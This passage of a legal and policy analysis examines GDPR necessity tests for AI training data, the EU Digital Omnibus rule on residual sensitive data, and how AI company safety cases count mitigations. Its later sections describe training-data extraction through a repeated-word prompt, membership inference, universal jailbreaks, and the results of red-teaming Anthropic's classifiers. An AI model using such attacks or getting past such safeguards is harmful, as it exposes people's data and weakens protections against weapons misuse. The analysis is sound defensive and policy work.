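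The same measure can be required by the necessity test in one case and be extra mitigation in another. If a model would learn just as well from invented names, the necessity test requires the developer to use them, and doing so does not count as mitigation in the balancing test. If the real names improve the model, replacing some of them anyway could be extra mitigation. Paragraph 100 makes this distinction explicit for technical measures by excluding from mitigation those that the developer needed to pass the necessity test.

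Which measures count as extra also changes over time. Website owners use a file called robots.txt to ask scrapers to stay away. In 2024 the EDPB listed respecting these requests as an extra measure, unless the necessity test already called for it. Its 2026 draft lists it as a step for complying with data minimisation. If the final version keeps that change, developers will find it harder to claim credit for respecting the requests.

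### The difficulty with paragraph 75

A developer first shows that it needs the data, and safeguards then help to justify using it. But according to paragraph 75 of the EDPB's opinion, technical safeguards "may also contribute to meet the necessity test". The EDPB is referring to measures that make people harder to identify without making the data fully anonymous.

On a narrow reading, a safeguard helps show necessity only when it changes the data the developer uses. For example, a hospital might replace patients' names with codes before training a model. The coded records are less intrusive than the originals, so the hospital has chosen the alternative that the test requires. In its 2026 draft, the EDPB suggests that coded or artificial data may be a less intrusive way to pursue the same purpose, which fits this reading.

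On a broad reading, any technical safeguard can help if it makes identification less likely. The hospital could then keep the names in its training data and point to a filter that stops the model from repeating them. The wording gives this reading some support. Paragraph 75 refers back to a list that covers measures on a model's outputs as well as its training data, although the EDPB accepts that output measures may do nothing to stop someone with direct access to the model from extracting data. The opinion also ties necessity to the effects on the people concerned, which a good filter reduces.

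The narrow reading is more convincing. If every safeguard could help show that data was necessary, a separate balancing test would have little purpose. It would also mean that the EDPB had reversed its main point about necessity in a short paragraph that begins with a hedge.

Even the broad reading does not help a developer who keeps personal data that contributes nothing to the model. Suppose a model trained without names is as good as one trained with names and fitted with a filter. The model without names is still less intrusive, because the safeguards in paragraph 75 fall short of anonymity and so leave some risk to the people named. A better filter reduces that risk but never makes keeping the names the less intrusive option.

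The choice of reading matters when leaving data out makes the model somewhat worse. Suppose a model that predicts hospital admissions loses accuracy without patients' ages and postcodes. On the narrow reading, the developer should try age bands and regions, and keep the exact details only if those fail. On the broad reading, the developer might keep the exact details from the start and rely on access controls and output filters. On either reading, if the developer needs a measure to pass the necessity test, that measure cannot count again in the balancing test.

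### How good does the alternative have to be?

A developer can nearly always say that a less intrusive alternative is slightly worse. The leading case on this is about a government register rather than AI.

Heinz Huber, an Austrian insurance agent, moved to Germany in 1996. The German authorities recorded his name, date of birth, marital status, passport details and movements in and out of the country in a central register of foreign nationals, but kept no such register of Germans. Huber asked the authorities to delete his data, they refused, and the dispute reached the European Court of Justice. One issue was whether Germany needed a central register, since about 7,700 local registers already held some of the same information on every resident.

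Miguel Poiares Maduro, the advocate general who advised the court, argued that for an alternative system, "it is enough for it to be able to perform adequately", a passage the EDPB quotes in a footnote. If the local registers could show who had a right to live in Germany, he thought the authorities should use them, even if a central register was more convenient or more effective.

The European Court of Justice was more lenient in *Heinz Huber v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2008). It held that a central register could be necessary if it let the authorities apply the residence rules more effectively, even if the local registers contained all the relevant data. It left the German court to decide whether the central register met that condition.

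The EDPB's phrase "just as effectively" is closer to the court's view than to the advocate general's, although the EDPB cites the advocate general without explaining the difference. Its opinion also isn't entirely consistent on this point. In the next sentence, the EDPB considers personal data unnecessary if the purpose is "also possible" without it, but an alternative can be possible without being equally effective.

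The choice of standard can decide whether safeguards matter. Suppose a chatbot writes a satisfactory letter 92 per cent of the time when trained on real names and 90 per cent of the time when trained on invented ones. If 90 per cent is good enough for the purpose, the advocate general's standard rules out the real names, however well the company protects them. Under the "just as effectively" standard, the two-point difference could make the real names necessary, and the company's safeguards would then count in the balancing test.

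The court's judgment carries more legal weight than the advocate general's non-binding advice. But the case concerned officials carrying out a public task under an older law, and a small improvement in a commercial chatbot is a weaker reason to use people's data. More training data will often produce some measurable gain, so if any gain were enough, the necessity test would exclude very little. That is hard to reconcile with the word "reasonably" in the recital.

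The judgment was much stricter about data that was not needed. Germany also used the register for statistics, and the court held that storing information about named individuals for that purpose could never be necessary, because anonymous information would do. The register's safeguards required officials to check, case by case, whether an authority asking for data needed it and what it would use it for. These checks played no part in the court's reasoning on statistics.

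For the residence rules, the European Court of Justice did include one safeguard in the necessity test. It held that only authorities with powers in that field could have access to the register. This limit applied in addition to the rule that the register could hold only necessary data, and did not excuse holding more.

### A flat ban on card security codes

Online shops ask for the three- or four-digit security code printed on a card to check that the buyer has the card. Under the payment card industry's data security standard, PCI DSS, merchants may collect the code to authorise a payment but may not store it afterwards, even encrypted, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Are merchants allowed to request card-verification codes/values from cardholders?* (2025).

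The ban covers even merchants that hold no card numbers. The council explains why in another note, *For PCI DSS, why is storage of sensitive authentication data (SAD)*. A criminal who steals security codes and email addresses from one shop can match them with card numbers and email addresses from another. Merchants also have no later use for the code, since they can take recurring payments without it.

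The standard allows merchants to keep card numbers, which they may need again, as long as they protect them. Encryption is an acceptable safeguard for the number but not for the security code. A merchant cannot justify keeping the code by arguing that its encryption is unusually good, so an inspector doesn't have to judge whether that is true.

This simple rule works because the code has only one use, which ends when the payment goes through. Most training data has no such clear limit on its usefulness, so a ban on all personal data in training would exclude much that models need. A ban is easier to justify for some categories. A chatbot is unlikely to need anyone's real social security number, for example, and the EDPB already recommends filters that recognise such numbers by their format. Banning these numbers from training data would avoid having to argue about necessity separately for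 every model.

### The industry's reply

Many companies think a strict view of what data is needed would make good AI models harder to build. CIPL, a think tank whose funders include the law firm Hunton and more than 85 member companies, argues that regulators should interpret data minimisation flexibly and consider what effective AI systems require. Pretraining often takes huge and varied datasets, and developers may not know which data matters until they have tested the model. Some personal data can also make a system fairer. For example, a company might need information about race and gender to check that a recruitment tool does not discriminate.

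The fairness argument is sound, and regulators largely accept it. The EDPB allows developers to use personal data to reduce bias if they state that purpose clearly and cannot achieve it effectively with anonymous or synthetic data. But this only justifies keeping data that a developer chose for a specific reason, not whatever else the scraper happened to collect.

The argument from uncertainty is weaker, because almost any data might prove useful later. According to CIPL's own summary of regulators' positions, the UK authority rejects "might be useful later" as a reason for using more data. CIPL also accepts that minimisation should stop companies from collecting data that would only be nice to have.

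CIPL goes further, describing data minimisation as permitting additional data if the benefit outweighs the risk to the people concerned. This replaces the necessity test with a balancing test. CIPL also favours more flexibility in pretraining, particularly where the developer has suitable safeguards. That position is close to the broad reading of paragraph 75, and it could let a developer with strong enough safeguards justify holding data it had never shown it needed.

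Yet CIPL's checklist is quite demanding. Under it, companies should record which less intrusive methods they considered and why those fell short, and find out how a smaller dataset affects the results and whether the gains from adding data level off. The obvious way to measure this is to train small models with and without a category of data and compare them. If the models without it do just as well, the data is unnecessary even by the industry's standard. It is harder to choose what to test a general-purpose model on, since its developer may not have decided what it is for.

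### Names and addresses in one training set

Suppose the invented chatbot company wants to train on 100,000 complaint letters from a public consumer forum. Each letter has the writer's real name and home address at the top. The company expects customers to ask the chatbot for similar letters, so it has a clear and lawful interest in the text.

The company should apply the necessity test to each part of a letter separately. The body shows how people explain a problem and ask for a refund, which is useful for the purpose. The chatbot learns from the heading that a formal letter begins with a name and address, but it would learn the same thing from invented names and addresses. The EDPB suggests this kind of replacement where the actual content of the data doesn't matter, and gives training large language models as an example.

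The company should therefore replace the headings before training, unless tests show that this makes the chatbot worse. Encrypting the files or adding a filter that stops the chatbot from giving out home addresses does not justify keeping the real headings.

Replacement will miss some cases. Software can easily find telephone numbers because they have a regular format, but names such as Rose and Mark are harder to find because they are also ordinary words. If the company's tool catches 98 per cent of the headings, 2,000 real ones remain, which the company doesn't need either. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) criticises how the EDPB handles this sort of situation, because the EDPB acknowledges in its draft that developers may not know exactly what they have collected but does not always adjust its requirements to match.

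A regulator could reasonably accept the 2,000 headings if the company used good tools, checked a sample by hand and had no practical way to find the rest. An output filter is then a sensible second safeguard, because it protects people whose data the company tried to remove but missed. Using the filter as a reason not to look for the data is harder to defend.

The company still has to pass the balancing test for the text of the letters. A complaint about a cancelled holiday might mention an illness or a divorce, and someone who knows the writer might recognise the story. Health information also needs a separate justification under stricter rules. The people who sent the letters probably did not expect to help train a chatbot. The company could let them opt out without giving a reason, and wait a few months before training to give them time to do so. Both measures could count in its favour,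 but replacing the names could not, because the necessity test already required that.

The answer would be different for other uses of names and addresses. A chatbot that helps with history homework needs to know that Marie Curie discovered radium, so replacing every name in the encyclopedia it learns from would ruin the chatbot. A delivery company that trains software to read parcel labels needs realistic names and addresses but doesn't need to know who lives where, so it could shuffle the names so that none stays with the right address.

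## What if the unneeded data is already inside a trained model?

Removing personal data from a trained model is much harder than removing it from a file, and often the only dependable method is to retrain the model without it. The European Union is negotiating a rule that would let developers keep some sensitive data they never needed, as long as they stop it from getting out. That is reasonable when a careful developer has missed some of the data, but the rule could also reward a developer who saved money by not looking for it until the model was finished.

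### How a model retains its training data

Suppose the chatbot company's software misses one of the complaint letters. The writer, Rose, gives her phone number and mentions her epilepsy, and the model trains on the unedited letter.

The model needs only general patterns to predict most of the letter in pretraining. For example, "I look forward to" usually comes before "hearing from you", and the model can learn that from thousands of other letters. But no general pattern predicts Rose's phone number, so the model can only improve on that line by retaining something about the digits. It is more likely to retain them if copies of the letter appear on several websites.

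Whatever the model has retained about Rose is spread across many weights that it also uses to process other text, so there is no separate record of her that an engineer could look up and delete. The EDPB describes such data as "absorbed" in the model's parameters and warns that people may still be able to extract it.

People can sometimes extract training data through an ordinary chat window. For their 2023 paper *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, which the EDPB cites, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues told ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually stopped and began reproducing training text, including real people's contact details.

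An attacker may also learn something about Rose without recovering any of the letter. In a *membership inference* attack, the attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in the training data, for example by checking whether the model predicts it unusually well. Finding that someone's record was included reveals little if the training data came from all over the web, but it reveals that they have HIV if a hospital trained the model only on patients with HIV.

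### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so a developer has good reason to argue that its model is anonymous even though the training data was not. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB accepts that this is possible but tells regulators to check each model. Two things must be insignificant:

- the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model
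- the likelihood that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident.

Regulators should consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Which means are reasonably likely depends on the cost, the time required, the available technology, and what else an attacker might know.

The likelihood has to be insignificant for every person in the data, so a low average is not enough. A model that reveals nothing about 999,999 people but reliably outputs Rose's phone number is not anonymous.

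An output filter can reduce only the second likelihood, because someone who has the weights can run the model without it. The EDPB says regulators should consider this kind of direct access. So if someone could plausibly get the weights and extract the number, even an excellent filter does not make the model anonymous.

How plausible that is depends on who can access the model. Regulators may demand less testing of a model that only a company's employees can use than of one that anybody can download. But they should also consider that the weights could be leaked or stolen, so keeping them private reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

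Testing is also limited because, as the EDPB points out, passing tests for every well-known attack shows only that a model resists those attacks. Before anyone tried the repeated-word trick, a company could have tested its chatbot extensively and missed that vulnerability. The developer also has to document its evidence. If a regulator can't confirm from the documents that the measures worked, it can find that the developer has failed to show compliance.

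The GDPR continues to apply to a model that fails the test. The model is not automatically illegal, but the developer needs a legal basis for running it as well as for having trained it. If the developer trained the model unlawfully but later manages to make it truly anonymous, the EDPB thinks the earlier breach should not affect the model's later use, so removing the data after training can still help legally.

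### The proposed rule for sensitive data

Article 9 of the GDPR also restricts the use of data about Rose's epilepsy. It prohibits using *special categories* of personal data, such as information about health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, unless a listed exception applies, and legitimate interest is not one of those exceptions.

The European Court of Justice interpreted the prohibition strictly in a 2023 case about Meta, which the EDPB quotes. The court held that if a company collects data in bulk and cannot separate out the sensitive items at the time, even one sensitive item brings the whole collection under the prohibition, unless an exception applies. One exception covers information that people have clearly chosen to make public, but finding something on a public website is not enough to show that they made that choice. On this reading, a single letter about epilepsy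 could make it unlawful to use millions of scraped documents.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a way out as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU digital law. A new Article 9(2)(k) would allow the use of sensitive data in developing and operating AI, on conditions set out in a new Article 9(5):

1. The developer must take appropriate measures to avoid collecting or otherwise using sensitive data.
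2. If it finds some anyway, in its datasets or in the model, it must remove it.
3. If removal would take disproportionate effort, it must effectively protect the data from being used to produce outputs and from reaching third parties.

Safety engineers would recognise the order, with removal first and safeguards only for what remains. The recital that explains the rule limits it to sensitive data that is "not necessary for the purpose of the processing". A hospital that needs health records to train a diagnostic model must rely on one of the existing exceptions instead. The chatbot company could rely on the new exception for Rose's epilepsy because it did not need that information.

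The recital's main example of disproportionate effort is having to re-engineer a model to remove memorised data. Deleting the letter from the training files takes seconds, but the finished model may still retain its contents. According to *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, a legal commentary from ztfr.eu, there is no obvious way to extract one person's contribution from a trained model. Since unlearning seldom removes information completely, the company would probably have to retrain the model, and few people would insist on that for one sentence about one person.

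The third condition gives output filters a role they don't have in the anonymity test. If the company cannot remove the information about Rose's epilepsy without retraining the model, a reliable filter could make it lawful under Article 9 to keep using the model. The model would still contain personal data, and the rest of the GDPR would still apply.

This would not work for an open-weight model, because publishing the weights gives third parties everything the model has memorised. A developer who knows that a model contains extractable sensitive data would have to remove that data or keep the weights private.

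### What the Council changed

The Commission's proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments. In April 2026 the Council's presidency proposed limiting the exception to "incidental and residual" processing, meaning processing of sensitive data that ends up in the system by accident. The Council's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), adopted that limit and added several others. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises the negotiating position the governments agreed on 21 October.

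| | Commission, November 2025 | Council draft, May 2026 | Council position, October 2026, in Cornelißen's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Data covered** | Sensitive data used in developing or operating AI | Only incidental and residual data, and nothing that users type into prompts | Only incidental and residual data |
| **Before training** | Take measures to avoid collecting it | The same, and the developer must not have planned to use it | No deliberate collection |
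| **If the developer finds it** | Remove it | Erase it | Delete it |
| **When it may stay** | Removal takes disproportionate effort | Erasure is impossible or takes *manifestly* disproportionate effort | Deletion is not technically possible |
| **If it stays** | Keep it out of outputs and away from third parties | The same, with no use for other purposes, and document and monitor the measures | Keep it out of outputs and away from third parties |

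Most of these changes make the rule stricter. Without the exclusion for prompts, a company could have called its users' medical questions incidental and kept them. The duty to keep records gives a regulator something to inspect later.

The most important difference is when the data may stay. Suppose retraining the chatbot without Rose's letter would cost €10 million. Under the Commission's text, the company can keep the model and filter it. The word "manifestly" in the May draft makes that harder in borderline cases, much as "gross disproportion" does in British safety law. It probably doesn't make it harder in this case, because the draft still gives re-engineering as its example.

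"Not technically possible" is a much higher threshold. Retraining is expensive but possible, so a strict regulator could order it. The company would reply that nobody can remove the letter from *this* model and that a retrained model is a different one. The outcome would depend on whether deleting data from a model includes replacing the model. Cornelißen's phrase is a German paraphrase in a news article and may be shorthand for the May wording, which mentions both technical impossibility and disproportionate effort. If technical impossibility is the only excuse in the October text, the governments have removed most of the developer's argument about cost.

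Parliament has not yet adopted a position. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects one in February 2027, after which Parliament, the Council and the Commission will negotiate the final text. That timetable may be optimistic, because Stroebele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reports that the political groups were still far apart in early October. Members of Parliament have also proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that tracks the negotiations. For now, the existing Article 9 applies, and it has no exception for leftover data.

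### Supporters and critics

The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion on the package in February 2026. The presidency of the Council of the EU cited the opinion in a note asking governments for their views on the new exception, two months before it proposed the limit to incidental data at the latest. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports with regret that the authorities also wanted to delete a separate article, which would have moved some power to interpret "personal data" away from the EDPB. The governments deleted that article.

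noyb, an Austrian privacy group, is fiercely critical of the October position. Its main target in noyb's *AI* (2026) is a different clause, Article 88bis, which names legitimate interest as a legal basis for AI development. noyb argues that this would make almost any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful, and that the safeguards the Council lists already apply without it. The second point is the stronger one. On the first, Cornelißen notes that companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned, and the Council's May draft explicitly kept that requirement.

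However, if Article 88bis makes web scraping easier to justify, developers will collect more sensitive data by accident and rely more often on the exception for leftover data.

In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil rights groups, welcomed the Council's first changes to the package, particularly the decision to leave the definition of personal data alone. EDRi warned in a later article, *The Digital Omnibus*, that dangerous risks remained.

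Others object to any special rule for AI. Latvia argued in comments to the Council of the EU (2026) that an exception for one technology undermines a law meant to treat all technologies alike. In *Making Simplification and Improvement Come True*, a response from the European Law Institute, Wendehorst (2026) also prefers a technology-neutral rule, but a more generous one. It would address the difficulty of finding a legal basis for every data point, and duties that a company can't fulfil immediately without disproportionate effort.

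The International Center for Law & Economics, which publishes Truth on the Market, recommended adopting the exception. Companies also object to the duty to remove sensitive data because searching for it is itself processing it. To find that Rose's letter mentions epilepsy, a classifier has to read the letter and label it as health information. Under the present law, a developer could therefore break the prohibition by trying to comply with it.

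This is a fair criticism of the present law, and the new exception would largely address it because it covers processing during development. The Council's limit to "incidental" processing leaves a gap, since searching for health data is deliberate. The exception is best read as including the search, because otherwise no developer could carry out the removal that the same rule requires. It would be better if the final text stated that the search is covered.

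The complaint is much weaker as a reason not to search. A developer can delete each document as soon as it is flagged and avoid building up a list of people with epilepsy. A developer who relies on an output filter also has to detect sensitive information every time the chatbot answers a question.

### The reward for looking late

Suppose that searching the training files for sensitive data would cost the chatbot company €300,000 and delay the launch by a month, while deleting whatever turned up would cost almost nothing. If the company instead trained first and looked afterwards, removing the data would require €10 million of retraining. The Commission's text would probably excuse the company from retraining, and it could add an output filter for €100,000 instead. By waiting, the company would save €200,000 and a month, but the sensitive data would stay in the model.

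The company might do even better by never looking for sensitive data in its model, because the duty to remove that data begins only when a developer identifies it.

The company can also make removal look disproportionate by handling each complaint separately, so that it never has to calculate the cost per person across everyone affected. Spending €10 million to retrain the model for Rose alone would be absurd. But if the model has memorised sensitive details about 50,000 people, one retraining run could remove them all for €200 per person, which a regulator might well consider proportionate.

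On paper, the duty to avoid collection prevents this behaviour. Under the May recital, the exception applies only if the developer has effectively implemented appropriate measures to avoid using sensitive data. A company that skipped the search before training would not qualify, so it could not use the cost of retraining as an excuse. The ordinary prohibition would apply, and the company would have trained its model on data it had no right to use.

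That answer depends on what counts as "appropriate". No search finds everything, so the presence of Rose's letter in the model does not prove that the company was careless. A regulator would have to reconstruct, perhaps years later, how hard the company looked and compare that with what was practical at the time. The EDPB's draft guidelines on web scraping would help by giving the regulator a list of precautions to check. The record-keeping duty in the May draft would help more if it covered searches before training, but the recital mentions documentation only after describing what to do when erasure is too difficult.

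Enforcement is harder because regulators must choose proportionate measures. If the company fails the test, the logical remedy is to withdraw or retrain the model. But by then the chatbot may have millions of users, and a €10 million retraining run may look excessive as a penalty for the same reason it did as a duty. A fine larger than the savings from delay would remove the incentive to wait without destroying the model, but Rose's information would still be in it.

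The rule would leave less to the regulator's judgement if the final text specified when to measure the effort of removal, which the May recital doesn't do. The effort could be measured from the time when a reasonable search would first have found the data. For the chatbot company, that would mean comparing the benefit of removal with a €300,000 search instead of a €10 million retraining run. A developer that had searched properly but missed something would still have its excuse.

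The excuse could also end when the developer next trains a model from scratch. The recital already calls for precautions throughout a system's life, but an explicit deadline would be easier to enforce. If the company builds a new version of the chatbot every year, it can delete Rose's letter from the files before the next training run with almost no effort. It would then need the filter for her epilepsy only until it retires the old version.

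## How do AI companies' safety cases count mitigations?

AI companies mostly count mitigations by how far they lower an estimated risk, and release a model once they judge the remaining risk acceptable. The European Commission's proposed rule on leftover sensitive data would make developers try removing it first. The main company frameworks have no such step, and the EU's code of practice for AI developers lists removal as one option among several.

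### Inability and safeguard arguments

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* uses two kinds of argument about misuse. In an *inability argument*, the developer argues that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm. In a *safeguard argument*, the developer accepts that the model may have the ability but argues that mitigations prevent harmful use.

The two arguments need different evidence. To show inability, testers have to find the most dangerous things the model can do. Refusals would hide some of these, so testers often use a "helpful-only" version, which answers everything, and let it use tools and make several attempts. If novices with that version get no further than novices with a search engine, the developer has a reasonable case. But a careless test can produce the same result if nobody prompts the model in the right way.

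To make a safeguard argument, the developer hires people to attack the safeguards, measures how often they succeed, and shows how quickly it can fix a weakness. The argument also depends on who the real attackers are and how long they will keep trying, which testers can't measure in a laboratory.

A developer that removes a hazard can make an inability argument, while one that adds a refusal or an output filter can make only a safeguard argument. Google DeepMind's paper treats removing a dangerous ability from a model as desirable but unsolved, so it concentrates on refusals, monitoring and restricted access. Later experiments with data filtering suggest that this view was too pessimistic for some kinds of knowledge.

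### Where the question of need drops out

The details differ between companies, but the usual sequence is this:

1. The company decides which harms to worry about and sets a threshold of ability for each.
2. It trains the model.
3. It tests whether the model has crossed a threshold.
4. If the model is clearly below the threshold, the company releases it on an inability argument.
5. If the model has crossed the threshold, or the company can't rule that out, it adds safeguards.
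6. It tests the safeguards and estimates the residual risk.
7. It releases the model if it finds that risk acceptable, and otherwise improves the safeguards or waits.

The sequence does not require anyone to ask whether the model needs the ability, either before step 2 or at step 5, when the company could still remove the knowledge instead of guarding it.

In the last step, a company may weigh benefits as well as risks, which is the closest it comes to considering whether the system needs a hazard. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's framework for catastrophic risks, requires an explanation of whether the benefits justify the risks, but the comparison covers models as a whole. Suppose the invented chatbot company puts the benefits of its assistant, which come from help with letters and homework, at 5,000 units and the residual risk from the assistant's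 knowledge of weapons chemistry at 1. The assistant passes easily, even though the weapons knowledge contributes nothing to those benefits. An assistant trained without the weapons text might offer the same benefits with almost none of that risk, but the company doesn't have to consider that option.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is a detailed public example of a safeguard argument. Anthropic's policy at the time required stronger protections, known as ASL-3, for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also required them when Anthropic couldn't rule out that a model had this ability. A developer can therefore turn to a safeguard argument because its inability argument failed, even if no one has shown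 that the model is dangerous.

The policy called for measures that would make Anthropic "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic took this to mean finding the most likely paths to harm and placing significant obstacles in them. It rejected stricter readings, such as covering every path or stopping every attempt, because the burden would be out of proportion to the benefits. It also counted only the harm that advanced AI adds beyond what attackers could have done with the tools of 2023.

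The attacker that most concerned Anthropic was someone without expertise who needed dozens of answers over weeks or months. Such a person would need a *universal jailbreak*, a technique that gets accurate, detailed answers to most questions in a field. At the time, anyone could go online and find universal jailbreaks for most AI models. Anthropic's main claim is that its safeguards make them rare for its own models and that it can respond quickly when one appears.

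| Layer | What it does | Evidence in the public version |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The model declines harmful requests | Anthropic accepts that public jailbreaks defeat refusals in most models |
| Real-time classifiers | Separate models screen questions and answers and block dangerous ones | Attacks by hired and volunteer testers, and automated tests |
| Offline monitoring | Slower, stronger classifiers look for jailbreaks afterwards | A description, without results |
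| Vetting | Approved users get a model without the real-time blocks | A description, without results |
| Bug bounty | Anthropic pays up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak | Testers found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic has a fix for each |
| Threat intelligence | Outside firms watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen credentials | A description, without results |
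| Rapid response | Anthropic retrains the classifiers on variations of a new jailbreak | The success rate of later attacks fell from 11 per cent to 0.53 per cent |

Every layer acts after pretraining. This was already true of the October 2024 plan that is still on Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026), which had four layers: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring, and finding and fixing jailbreaks.

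Almost all the numbers in the report concern the real-time classifiers. In a public challenge, Anthropic asked participants to extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four did so on all eight, and they needed about 50 hours on average. In an earlier trial, 405 invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. These results are good reason to think universal jailbreaks take skill and patience. But 339 people got at least one answer, which matters if a single answer is enough to help someone do harm.

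Anthropic also argues that jailbreaks make the model less useful. It scored answers by how many relevant details they contained, and says that an unguarded model scored "consistently much higher" than the jailbroken ones. Across all eight questions, the successful jailbreaks' total score was about 69 per cent of the unguarded model's, and on one question they scored slightly higher. Anthropic points out that participants moved on as soon as they had a passing answer. A determined attacker might therefore have recovered more than 69 per cent.

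In automated tests, the classifiers intended for release blocked 99.7 per cent of about 10,000 attempts that applied known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions, so about 30 got through. They also blocked 98.3 per cent of attacks that testers had used successfully against an early version, compared with 93.1 per cent for the previous system. Both results are encouraging, but the tests used only attacks that Anthropic already knew about.

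The human tests have a similar weakness, because the participants attacked earlier classifiers than the ones Anthropic released. The released classifiers are smaller and designed to raise fewer false alarms, and Anthropic acknowledges that they may be less robust as a result. Blocking more attacks can also increase false alarms. When Anthropic retrained a classifier to stop new jailbreaks, the share of harmless questions it blocked in one set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent.

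In the report's smallest and most informative experiment, Anthropic gave 24 people with scientific training but no background in biology up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had an unguarded model, and eight had a guarded model with a tool that applied a known jailbreak. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than the other two, which did about equally well.

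The result supports the safeguards, since even a working jailbreak gave little help. But with eight people in each group, the test could easily have missed a real difference between groups, and Anthropic warns that other jailbreaks may degrade the answers less. The experiment also suggests that the hazard is real, because the model without safeguards did help novices with a dangerous task.

Anthropic then estimates that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak will be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or up to about 36 to 73 days a year. The remaining risk also depends on how those days are spread out, so the estimate doesn't show that the safeguards remove 80 to 90 per cent of the risk, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they do. Scattered days would keep interrupting an attacker who needs weeks of help, though a patient one could save up questions for the next opening,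 while 36 days in a row might cover a whole project.

### What would defeat the argument

Anthropic's conclusion assumes that attackers need sustained help and want the kinds of weapon its classifiers look for. Anthropic thinks these assumptions hold for most of the risk, but it has no confident view on whether a novice could get a useful plan in one short conversation and carry it out alone. If one could, a jailbreak that worked for an afternoon could be enough. The classifiers would still help in that case, but Anthropic claims much less assurance from them.

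An attacker could also get sustained help without a public jailbreak. Anthropic considers attackers who find a jailbreak themselves, buy one on the black market, steal a trusted customer's credentials, or steal the model's weights. It also considers attackers who use a copy of the model that someone else stole and released, or who piece together what they need by asking innocent-looking questions. Anthropic judges each of these routes unlikely. For example, it argues that a black-market jailbreak is useful only until someone reports it for the bounty. But the public version gives no probabilities for these routes, so readers can't calculate the combined risk.

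The classifiers can also stop working. Anthropic says in a footnote that it would treat an outage as somewhat worse than a period when a universal jailbreak was available, if the model kept answering harmful questions during the outage.

A jailbreak, a stolen password and a stolen set of weights are all dangerous because the model has hazardous knowledge. Removing some of that knowledge would make each of them less useful to an attacker, but the report doesn't include removal among its measures. The only data filtering it mentions is for text that customers supply to adapt a model. Anthropic was also looking into filtering pretraining data, since Chen and colleagues published its experiments the same year, but its safety argument didn't compare the two approaches.

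### What the frameworks require

None of the main frameworks requires removal or ranks it first.

| Framework | Place of removal | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026 | Absent | How much risk remains after mitigation, and whether the benefits justify it |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Absent from its examples of safeguards against misuse | That safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm |
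| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Absent from its examples of safeguards | That safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Listed as an option | That the risks are acceptable |

In its current policy, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its ASL-3 ones for models that could help novices make chemical or biological weapons. It also recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" that its models won't make catastrophic harm by individuals or small teams significantly more likely. A developer could meet that standard by removing the dangerous knowledge from the model, but Anthropic expects the argument to involve restrictions on the model's behaviour or quick detection of misuse, together with precautions against theft.

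The policy also requires a Risk Report every three to six months. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) links to a redacted one from August 2026. Each report must describe mitigations in security, deployment safeguards and alignment, and analyse the "leftover risk" that they don't address. The policy doesn't require the reports to say what a dangerous ability is for, or whether Anthropic could have left it out.

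One clause could indirectly lead Anthropic to remove hazards. Anthropic promises a significant effort to match a competitor's results if it has strong evidence that the competitor's mitigation is significantly better than its own and costs about the same or less. A competitor that showed data filtering to be effective at low cost could trigger this promise, though Anthropic would not necessarily delay a model to keep it.

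OpenAI's framework sets two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. Its examples of safeguards against malicious users are resistance to jailbreaks, monitoring, and giving trusted users more access. OpenAI has filtered weapons material out of pretraining data for at least one model, so it sometimes does more than its framework requires.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that Astra, then an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI isolated its test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, monitored its reasoning, and paused work that didn't meet the new security requirements. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating and called for stronger safeguards. OpenAI described no plan to remove the ability, which is understandable for hacking because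 defenders use the same skills to find and fix flaws.

OpenAI also said in August that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It appears not to have published the new version by early December. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that the company was still working on a framework for its newer practices. It also proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier training run continues with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The developer would then have to make part of the safety argument while it can still change what the model learns. But the guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents. The summary in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*,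 from November, is also about containing, aligning and monitoring models.

Google DeepMind's framework works similarly. Once a model reaches a "critical capability level", the company develops safeguards and explains in a safety case why they are adequate. The framework's examples of safeguards are further safety training, filtering and detection of misuse, and procedures for responding to misuse.

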